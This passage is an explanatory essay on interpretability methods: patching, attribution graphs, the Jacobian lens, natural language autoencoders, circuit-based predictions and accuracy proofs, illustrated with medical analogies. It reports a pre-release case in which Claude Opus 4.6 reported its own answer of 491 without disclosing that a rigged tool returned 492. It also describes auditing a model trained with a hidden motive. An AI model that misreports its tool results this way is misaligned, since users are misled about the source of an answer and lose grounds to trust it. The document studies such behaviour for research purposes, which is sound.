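If the patched run moves toward "Paris", the patched activation carries information that affects which answer the model gives. Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 90 percent in the clean run, 2 percent in the corrupted run and 68 percent in the patched run. The patch has restored 66 of the 88 percentage points, or three quarters of the difference. Researchers repeat this for every layer and token to map where the relevant information is. A full map of a large model takes a lot of computation, so they often estimate the effects from the model's gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each activation would change the output.

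Patching finds only what differs between the two inputs. Both questions ask for a city, so this pair can't reveal which part of the model determines that the answer should be a city. The pair therefore needs to differ in whatever the hypothesis is about. To test whether the diagnostic system uses the scanner shortcut, an investigator would want two scans of similar spots from different machines. To test whether it uses the outline, they would want scans of a ragged spot and a smooth one from the same machine.

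Researchers can also remove a component, which they call ablation. The simplest way is to set its activation to zero, but the network may never be in that state in ordinary use, so a worse answer may come from the disruption rather than from losing the information the component carried. Replacing the activation with its average value usually disrupts the network less.

In steering, researchers add a chosen direction v to an activation h, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. If adding the direction for "ragged edge" raises the score for cancer, the network can respond to that direction as the explanation predicts. This doesn't show that the network normally does so, since adding almost any direction with a large enough α will change the output somehow. A good experiment therefore compares the chosen direction with a random one of the same size, and checks whether the output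 changed in the predicted way or just got worse.

### Attribution graphs

Patching and steering test one suspected cause at a time. An attribution graph, by contrast, is a diagram that estimates how all the features active on one prompt contributed to one output. Researchers used this kind of diagram to find the two paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

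Researchers begin by training a substitute for the part of each layer that processes each token separately. Its training objective, like a sparse autoencoder's, combines a squared error with a penalty for active features, but the substitute predicts the original part's output rather than reconstructing its own input. A feature at one layer can also contribute to every later layer. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

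Next, they run the substitute on the prompt they want to explain. Where its output differs from the original's, they add a correction, which appears in the graph as an "error node" with no interpretation. They also hold attention fixed at the original model's pattern. With these adjustments, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.

They can then calculate how much each feature contributed to each later one:

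contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight of its connection to the later feature

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2 to the "say Austin" feature's input. Since attention is fixed, these contributions add up to the later feature's total input. The full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove those that matter little to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the behavior explained by about 20 percent. They then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

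The result is a hypothesis about the original model, because the substitute can give the same output by different steps. Without the corrections, the best substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph can show what information reached a token but not why the model moved it there.

So the researchers test the graph by intervening in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" and a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". If the step through Texas matters, replacing Texas with another state should change the capital the model names. The researchers suppressed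 the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

In the addition example, such tests support one part of the explanation better than another. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The path for rough size was mostly unaffected, so the tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit became 8, as it would be if 9 were added to 9. When they instead suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would give a last digit of 2. The experiments are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but much weaker evidence for any simple rule about what the last-digit path does when one of its inputs is missing.

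Attribution graphs are also far from being a routine check that a doctor could order for every scan. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

### The Jacobian lens

Researchers can also read an activation as a list of words, which takes less computation. The last step of a language model turns its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. In the logit lens, a method from 2020, researchers apply this step to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. This works fairly well near the end of a model and badly near the beginning, because a concept may have different patterns at different layers.

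The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced, corrects for those differences. A Jacobian is a table that gives, for each number in one list, how much it changes when each number in another list changes slightly. The researchers calculated the Jacobian from the activation at a given layer ℓ to the final activations at the same token and all later ones, and averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

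J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

To read an activation h_ℓ, they multiply it by this table and then apply the model's usual last step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the result, W_U is the table that turns a final activation into token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The Jacobian is averaged over many prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes what an activation generally makes the model likely to write with how the model uses it in that particular context.

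The method produces a ranked list of words. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it wrote only 49, but the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers, in the order the calculation requires.

Researchers can also use the lens to intervene on an activation by swapping the amounts of two words' directions in it and leaving the rest unchanged. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar hidden intermediate step, the swap produced the predicted answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

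The swap could have changed the answer directly if the direction for "spider" already contained some "8". To check this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate step with swapping the answer itself. Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it arrived at 8.

The lens is new, and the outside evidence is mixed. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compares it with the logit lens on two small models and finds it worse at all 11 layers of one and at 22 of 23 layers of the other. This is a reason not to assume the lens works on every model, though it doesn't refute the results on Claude, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions add a lot of noise to the average. Their version calculates a separate Jacobian for each group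 of similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than the original lens.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that every version of the lens shows the values a model is working with but not how it computes them. Seeing 21 in the list, for example, doesn't show how the model got there from 4 and 17. The basic lens is also limited to single-token concepts.

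### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of words with a few short paragraphs. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, produces an activation from the description alone. The idea is that if the original activation can be rebuilt from the description, the description must have captured much of what was in it.

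Training makes the reconstruction loss as small as possible:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the verbalizer's description of it, AR(z) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from that description, and E means the average over many activations and descriptions. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its output closer to the original activation. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training reinforces the ones that led to the closest reconstructions.

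The size of L means little by itself, because it depends on how much activations vary in the first place. The researchers therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

The denominator is the loss from ignoring the description and always guessing the average activation, h̄. An FVE of 0 means the NLA does no better than this guess, and an FVE of 1 means it rebuilds every activation perfectly. If guessing the average gave a loss of 0.50 and the NLA a loss of 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

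This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so two copies of a language model could develop a private code. The researchers made this less likely by first training both copies on text summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where the text broke off. This first stage alone brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. However, the NLA therefore started out imitating another model's guesses about what activations contain, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

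The researchers checked for a private code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. They also tested whether the descriptions became more informative to people during training, using cases where they knew what information the activation should contain. The descriptions did improve, although some of the gains were small. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 percent.

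Because the descriptions include some false statements, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading them for recurring themes and confirming what they suggest by other methods. NLAs are most useful for suggesting hypotheses nobody had considered, including that a model suspects it is being tested. In one experiment, researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI agent with an NLA but no access to the model's training data found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even when it had other interpretability tools.

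### Information that is present and information that is used

Sparse autoencoders, the Jacobian lens and NLAs can show that an activation contains a piece of information, but not that the model used it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment that distinguishes containing information from using it. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 Spanish passages with various tasks, and "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens's output for every task. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations.

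| Task | Output before the swap | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through (it contained a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

The same pattern held across eight passages. Some part of the model must keep track of the language to write fluent Spanish, but the researchers changed a different part. Someone who read only the lens would have seen "Spanish" each time and might have concluded that it explained all four outputs.

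Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the same reasoning to an NLA in a rhyme experiment. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The model may have planned its rhyme, the carrot may have activated an association with rabbits that played no part in choosing the rhyme, or the verbalizer may have guessed "rabbit" from other information in the activation. All three explanations predict that "rabbit" will appear in the description, so its presence does little to distinguish them. Only the first predicts that changing the information about the rabbit at the end of the first line will change the last word of the second.

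The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one resulting activation from the other. The difference was a direction representing the edit, which they added to the model's activation at the end of the first line. When they added it strongly enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

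The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The model may still have planned its rhyme when the edit failed. The plan might have its main effect at a different layer or be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor might have rebuilt it badly. A stricter version of the test, which replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited description, had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6. It worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, for which earlier research had found the layer where the planning takes place. Failed interventions are therefore weaker evidence about whether a model uses some information than successful ones are.

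Even the successes could have occurred without planning, because adding a "mouse" direction could make a model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. Lindsey and colleagues had found evidence against this explanation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They suppressed the planned rhyme and added a different word, "green", at one token at a time, and the ending changed only when they intervened at the end of the first line.

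Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found further evidence in a different task. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They then edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers earned a penalty, and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. This increased the share of odd numbers more than steering in a random direction did. The edit didn't mention any particular number, so it can't have worked just by making the model more likely to say a specific word. But the tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and the researchers couldn't easily reproduce it on the public version of the model.

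### A correct answer and a rigged tool

In early 2026, while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers at Anthropic noticed that it sometimes misreported what its tools had returned. In one case, a user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model had been told that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons, but also that it should report results accurately. It reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned 492.

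According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a first look at its activations found features related to bugs and deception. This raised the worry that the model had misreported the result on purpose. A user who saw only the reply would have had no reason to suspect anything, because the answer was right.

The NLA's descriptions suggested a less alarming explanation, that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then used that answer in its reply instead of the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this against an attribution graph. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the reply, but attention drew more strongly on the earlier answer, so the model wrote 491.

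The descriptions mentioned deception only from the point where the model gave the wrong report. The researchers take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. In another test that fits this reading, Anthropic had the model write the user's next message, and it produced questions such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" The timing makes a plan to deceive less likely but can't exclude one, since neither the features nor the descriptions capture everything in an activation.

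The most important finding for the user is that the model calculated 491 itself, and the only other source it consulted gave a different answer. Someone who asks a model to run code and then gets a number will naturally believe that the code produced it. That would be an excellent reason to accept the number, because computers almost never make mistakes in simple arithmetic. In this case, the user believed a correct answer for a mistaken reason. Knowing where the number came from leaves the user with only the model's record at arithmetic as a reason to trust it.

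The explanation doesn't show that 491 is correct. The researchers knew that because they knew the answer to the problem. It also doesn't show how the model got 491, since tracing the reply back to an "ends in 91" feature doesn't reveal whether a sound procedure activated that feature. And because attribution graphs hold attention fixed, this one can't explain why the model attended more to the earlier answer than to the tool's result.

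The evidence that the earlier answer caused the reply is also somewhat weaker than the evidence that "Texas" led to "Austin", because neither account of the case describes a direct test. Such a test would suppress the "ends in 91" features in the model itself and check whether the model then outputs 492. A graph only estimates how much each feature contributed, using a substitute for parts of the model.

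The user would most like to know what happens when the tool is right and the model's own calculation is wrong. If the model again reported its earlier answer, it would give a false number and present it as the output of the code. Because the two answers compete, the model could report either one, and tracing a single reply doesn't show how often it would report each.

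## What a known mechanism says about untested cases

The strongest argument for looking inside a model is that if we know how it works, we may also know something about how it will handle cases unlike the ones people have checked, such as scans from a hospital new to the doctor's system.

### Two rules with the same record

Suppose the doctor knows that her system follows either a sound rule, based on the outline of the spot, or the scanner shortcut. Both are right on 97 percent of scans from her own hospital. At another hospital, where the choice of machine has nothing to do with how sick the patient is, the sound rule is still right 97 percent of the time, but the shortcut is right only 60 percent of the time. (These numbers are invented.) If she thinks the two rules equally likely, the accuracy she should expect at the other hospital is:

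0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 60% = 78.5%

More testing at her own hospital won't change this figure. A correct answer on a familiar scan has a probability of 97 percent under either rule, and a wrong answer 3 percent, so neither shifts the odds between the rules. After ten thousand familiar scans, she will know the 97 percent figure very precisely and still have no idea which rule the system follows. (She could learn something from which scans it got wrong, if the two rules fail on different ones, but not from the number.)

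Now suppose that researchers inspect the system. Their method leads them to report "sound" for 80 percent of systems that follow the sound rule and for 30 percent of systems that follow the shortcut. If they report "sound", the probability that the system follows the sound rule becomes:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 73%

The expected accuracy at the other hospital rises to about 87 percent. If they report "shortcut", the probability of the sound rule falls to 22 percent and the expected accuracy falls to about 68 percent.

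The inspection is useful because people can act on the result, even though it doesn't improve the system itself. Suppose a junior doctor at the other hospital would be right on 75 percent of scans without help. If nobody inspects the system, his best option is to follow it every time, with an expected accuracy of 78.5 percent. With an inspection, he can follow the system after a report of "sound" and use his own judgment after "shortcut", which raises his expected accuracy to about 82 percent.

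Two correct answers on scans from the other hospital are nearly as strong evidence as an inspection report of "sound". The report multiplies the odds in favor of the sound rule by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and each correct answer multiplies them by 0.97/0.60, or about 1.6. Ten correct answers in a row multiply the odds by more than 120. An inspection this unreliable therefore adds little if someone can get biopsy results for even a few patients at the other hospital. It adds much more if nobody can, or if nobody has thought to collect the cases on which the shortcut fails.

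*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) discusses the view that extensive testing partly removes the need to understand a system. Schuster and Boge object that it is unclear how to judge when the tests are numerous and varied enough. In the example, the doctor learns more from two scans from the right hospital than from ten thousand from the wrong one, but she has to know which hospital is the right one. Inspecting the system can also help her choose what to test. If researchers find a feature for scanner traces, she knows to test the system on scans from a different machine, even if they can't tell her how much the feature matters.

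The benefit depends on the 80 and 30 percent figures. If researchers reported "sound" equally often for both rules, the inspection would add nothing, however detailed it was. They can estimate the two figures only by testing their method on systems whose rules they know by other means.

### Asthma and pneumonia

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it is later used on. Researchers call the later cases out of distribution. The shift can come from a new hospital, a new machine, or even people starting to use the model.

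In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model, which learned readable if-then rules from the same kind of data, produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the case.

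Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients in the data. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. Tests on more patients from the same hospitals would therefore have confirmed the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The rule would have failed once hospitals acted on it, because they would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had been keeping them alive.

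The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. They couldn't read its rules, but it had probably also learned to treat asthma as lowering a patient's risk. They could have corrected that error, but they were more worried that the network had learned similar patterns nobody knew about. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a model whose graphs show how much each factor adds to a patient's risk. It too treated asthma as lowering the risk, and it did the same for chronic lung disease.

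The asthma case is good evidence that reading a model's rules can reveal a danger that its track record doesn't show. But the asthma rule looked like any other rule, and only people who already knew about asthma could tell it was a shortcut. If the rule had been about something doctors don't yet understand, nobody would have known to object.

### Predicting how a network will treat new cases

Scientists often judge an explanation by whether it correctly predicts something nobody has seen. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from 1862, when Charles Darwin examined an orchid whose nectar lay at the end of a tube almost 30 centimeters long. Darwin reasoned that something must pollinate the flower, so he predicted that Madagascar had a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Other naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

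In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to make predictions of this kind about neural networks. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to accept or reject strings of parentheses. A network could learn a counting rule, which accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or a nesting rule, which also requires each closing parenthesis to come after the opening one it matches. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a network could get a perfect score in training by learning either rule. Every network reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings.

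The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. Some networks accepted nearly all of these strings, as the counting rule requires, and others rejected most of them. A few unexpectedly accepted a string only if it began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the familiar strings that a network should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, even a correct account of how these networks handled familiar strings would have led to the wrong prediction about new ones.

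In most cases, the internals helped. A transformer has several attention heads, units that determine how much information to take from each earlier token. In some networks, certain heads treated a position differently if more parentheses had closed than opened by that point, which the nesting rule forbids. Networks whose heads did this on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to new strings.

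However, when the researchers disabled these heads, some turned out to have been working against the nesting rule. The heads were a sign of the rule without being the mechanism behind it, much as a rash can be a reliable sign of measles without causing the fever. Also, how much a head mattered on familiar strings was only weakly related to how much it mattered on new ones. The sign is credible because Li and colleagues compared it with the behavior of many networks on new strings. Anyone who used it to predict another network's behavior would be relying on the sign's track record rather than that network's own.

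Other evidence suggests that causes are usually the better guide. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) looked for features that predict whether a language model's answer is correct, on tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. On unfamiliar cases, features that helped to cause the model's behavior predicted correctness better than features chosen without regard to causes. A feature that only accompanies correct answers on familiar cases is more likely to stop predicting them when the cases change than one that helps produce them. This result is compatible with Li and colleagues' because they predicted which rule a network would follow, while Huang and colleagues predicted whether particular answers were right.

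Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, worked with larger networks and ordinary images. They extracted the circuit that an image classifier uses for each class of object, and compared these circuits across visual styles such as photographs and sketches. Their score is:

average similarity of circuits for the same class − average similarity of circuits for different classes

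A classifier gets a high score if it recognizes dogs in much the same way in every style but recognizes horses differently. Across 48 classifiers, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a style left out of training, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The best measure that compared only activations reached 0.58. The researchers tested but did not prove the assumption behind the score, that a classifier with better accuracy on new styles also has better-preserved circuits.

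A ranking would help a hospital choose between several systems, but a doctor couldn't use it to work out whether the system she already has will be right on 97 percent of the new scans or 60 percent. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), which argues for using interpretability to predict behavior on new cases, acknowledges that detecting failures on those cases is still a significant challenge.

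### A network that adds on a circle

The best-understood example is a small transformer described in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained it to do modular addition, which is addition on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Their clock had 113 positions, numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 30 = 17.

The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest, so it must have memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. A memorized table and a general method would give the same answers on the training pairs, so they are another example of two rules that agree on all familiar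 inputs.

By studying the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network uses the following method.

1. It turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The network represents the angle by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle.
2. It adds the two angles using standard identities from trigonometry: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). If the sum goes past a full turn, the point comes back around the circle, just as on a clock.
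3. It compares the result with every possible answer c by computing cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). A cosine is largest, at 1, when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which is the case for the right answer.
4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results, and gives the answer with the highest total.

The network needs several values of k because with only one, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. For 100 + 30, the right answer is 17, which scores 1 for every k. When k is 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, because it is eight steps from 17 and eight steps make almost exactly one full turn of the circle. For the other four values of k, 25 scores about −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. With equal weights, its total is 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

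The evidence for this account is unusually good. The five cosines explain 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores for possible answers. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network clearly worse, while keeping only those five reduced its loss, the measure of error that training is designed to minimize, by 70 percent.

The identities hold for all numbers, so if the network computes them accurately enough, it will be right about pairs outside its training data for the same reason it is right about the pairs it trained on. Correct answers on the training pairs alone could not have supported that conclusion, no matter how many there were.

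Nanda and colleagues also measured how well the network would have done at each stage of training using only the five key frequencies. The general method began to form after about 1,400 passes, but accuracy on unseen pairs didn't rise sharply until after about 9,400. In principle, someone could have found the general method inside the network before it showed up in tests. But the researchers knew which frequencies to look for only because they had studied the finished network, and they couldn't predict when accuracy would improve.

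The example is also easy because a computer can check all 12,769 pairs almost instantly, so nobody needs to understand the network to trust it. And what researchers learn about one network may not apply to the next. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes earlier findings that different training settings produce different circuits for the same task. Similarly, Biderman and colleagues point out that when researchers find a circuit in one language model, they typically don't know whether it exists in a larger model or in one trained from a different random starting point.

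The account also didn't explain how the network's middle layer did the multiplication in step 2. It described only what went into the layer and what came out. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this layer in a related family of networks, which use a method called the pizza algorithm on a clock with 59 positions. Each neuron contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle, and the rectangles together approximate the area under a curve, which equals the cosine the network needs.

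In the pizza algorithm, a network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. If the points are nearly opposite each other, their average is close to the center of the circle and gives little indication of direction. The formula for the score of an answer c reflects this weakness:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

These networks get every pair right, though someone who knew only the pizza algorithm would expect them to struggle with opposite points. The first factor is close to zero for those pairs, so the algorithm would barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice the main frequency, which favors the right answer exactly where the main wave fails.

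### Proofs of minimum accuracy

An explanation of how a network works isn't enough to establish how often the network is right, because the parts left out of the explanation might cause errors. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to turn an explanation into a proof that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure.

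*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general scheme. Researchers write a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of the network, and calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The program uses the explanation to decide which calculations to skip, and assumes the worst wherever the network might deviate from it. A false explanation can therefore make the guaranteed minimum uselessly low, but never too high. When this works for a network, people don't have to take the researchers' word for the explanation.

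Gross and colleagues used the known mechanism to derive accuracy guarantees for 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copy the numbers they attend to. With only about 16.8 million possible inputs, the researchers could check every one and compare their guarantees with the true accuracy.

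| Type of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% (the true accuracy) |
| Use the division of the network into parts to check fewer inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of what the parts do | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

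The proof with 34 million operations saves nearly all the work and loses less than 5 percentage points of guaranteed accuracy. It works because a network of this type will be right about an input if it is right about certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers. The shorter proofs simplify more and give much weaker guarantees. Some guaranteed an accuracy close to zero for networks that are almost always right.

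The main reason is that errors compound in a proof. A simplified description of one part of a network is usually slightly wrong. In the real network, the errors from several parts don't all push the answer in the same wrong direction, but a proof has to assume they might unless someone can show why they don't. In one case, the resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up. If they are right, even a very good understanding of a large network might not lead to a useful proof.

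Later work on other small networks had mixed results. Yip and colleagues proved that the relative error of their rectangle approximation is at most 48 to 70 percent, depending on the frequency, but the actual error is 3 to 5 percent. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied 100 networks that compute the result of rearranging five objects twice. Their proofs guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it takes to check every input. For roughly half of the networks, the proven minimum accuracy was zero.

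Wu and colleagues examined the networks without a useful guarantee and found that many didn't work the way their explanation described. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a guarantee of zero for all 100, although interventions had seemed to fit it. When Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the earlier explanation could not be true, the results still seemed to fit it. A low guarantee isn't evidence that a network is inaccurate, because it may only mean that nobody understands the network well enough or that the proof was more conservative than it had to be.

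According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), proofs of accuracy are still limited to small models because the techniques are hard to scale. Researchers have made more progress by proving weaker properties. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) find circuits in image classifiers that provably give nearly the same output as the whole network for every input within a certain distance of a given image. They report that circuits found by standard methods, which test only a sample of inputs, can stop matching the network after a tiny change to the image. Such a guarantee covers only whether the circuit matches the network, so both could still be wrong about the image.

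*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for proving that an attention head will keep attending most to the same token when the numbers representing the text change slightly. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two heads in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, that earlier researchers had identified as detecting repeated names. The proof succeeded on all 60 test sentences for one head, but on only one for the other. By their calibration, even changes two to four times as large as those tested would cover only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different word, so the proofs don't extend to any other sentence. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, the method certified 41.1 percent of cases and took about 45 minutes for each.

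*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) considers changes of wording, which matter more in practice. It proves limits on how far a sparse autoencoder or similar substitute can depart from the model when someone replaces words with synonyms. The paper's tools can't yet handle a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff check one layer at a time. At one layer of GPT-2, they could prove that only 2 or 3 of the 20 most active features would remain among the top 20. The substitute may not cause all of this instability, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's own prediction of the next word 21 percent of the time.

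Even if these methods worked on large models, they couldn't yet give the doctor a minimum accuracy for her system. A proof of accuracy needs a formal definition of the right answer for every input. That definition takes one line for addition or finding the largest number, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show cancer, so programmers trained a network on examples instead.

### Evidence of mechanism in medicine

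People in medicine have long disagreed about whether knowing how a treatment works should count in its favor. Clinical trials give a treatment a track record, and laboratory research can show how it affects the body. The evidence-based medicine movement, which became influential in the 1990s, ranks trials far above reasoning about mechanisms.

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that to establish that one thing causes another, scientists need evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to how often the effect occurs and evidence of a mechanism connecting the two. The pneumonia data show why statistics may not be enough. Patients with asthma died less often because they received intensive care, not because asthma protects the body from pneumonia. Critics of Russo and Williamson point out that doctors rightly accept some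 drugs that work by unknown means, so evidence of a mechanism can't always be necessary. The weaker claim that such evidence can add to evidence from trials is easier to defend.

Plausible mechanisms have also misled doctors. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed the drugs encainide and flecainide after heart attacks because survivors with many extra heartbeats, a common problem, are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs suppress extra heartbeats. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but they could also cause fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm.

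For decades, doctors also advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, partly because a baby on its back might choke on vomit. This turned out to increase the risk of sudden infant death. In 2005, Ruth Gilbert and colleagues estimated that a systematic review of the evidence available in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in the United Kingdom. An investigator who finds a sensible circuit in an AI model is in a similar position to those doctors if other parts of the model also affect the answer.

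Mechanisms are probably most useful in medicine when there is no trial on the people in question. In *Across the Boundaries*, Daniel Steel (2008) examines how scientists extend results from one population to another, such as from rats to humans. This seems circular, because scientists can't tell whether rats are a good guide to humans without knowing that the relevant mechanism is similar in both. But if they already knew the human mechanism that well, they wouldn't need to study rats.

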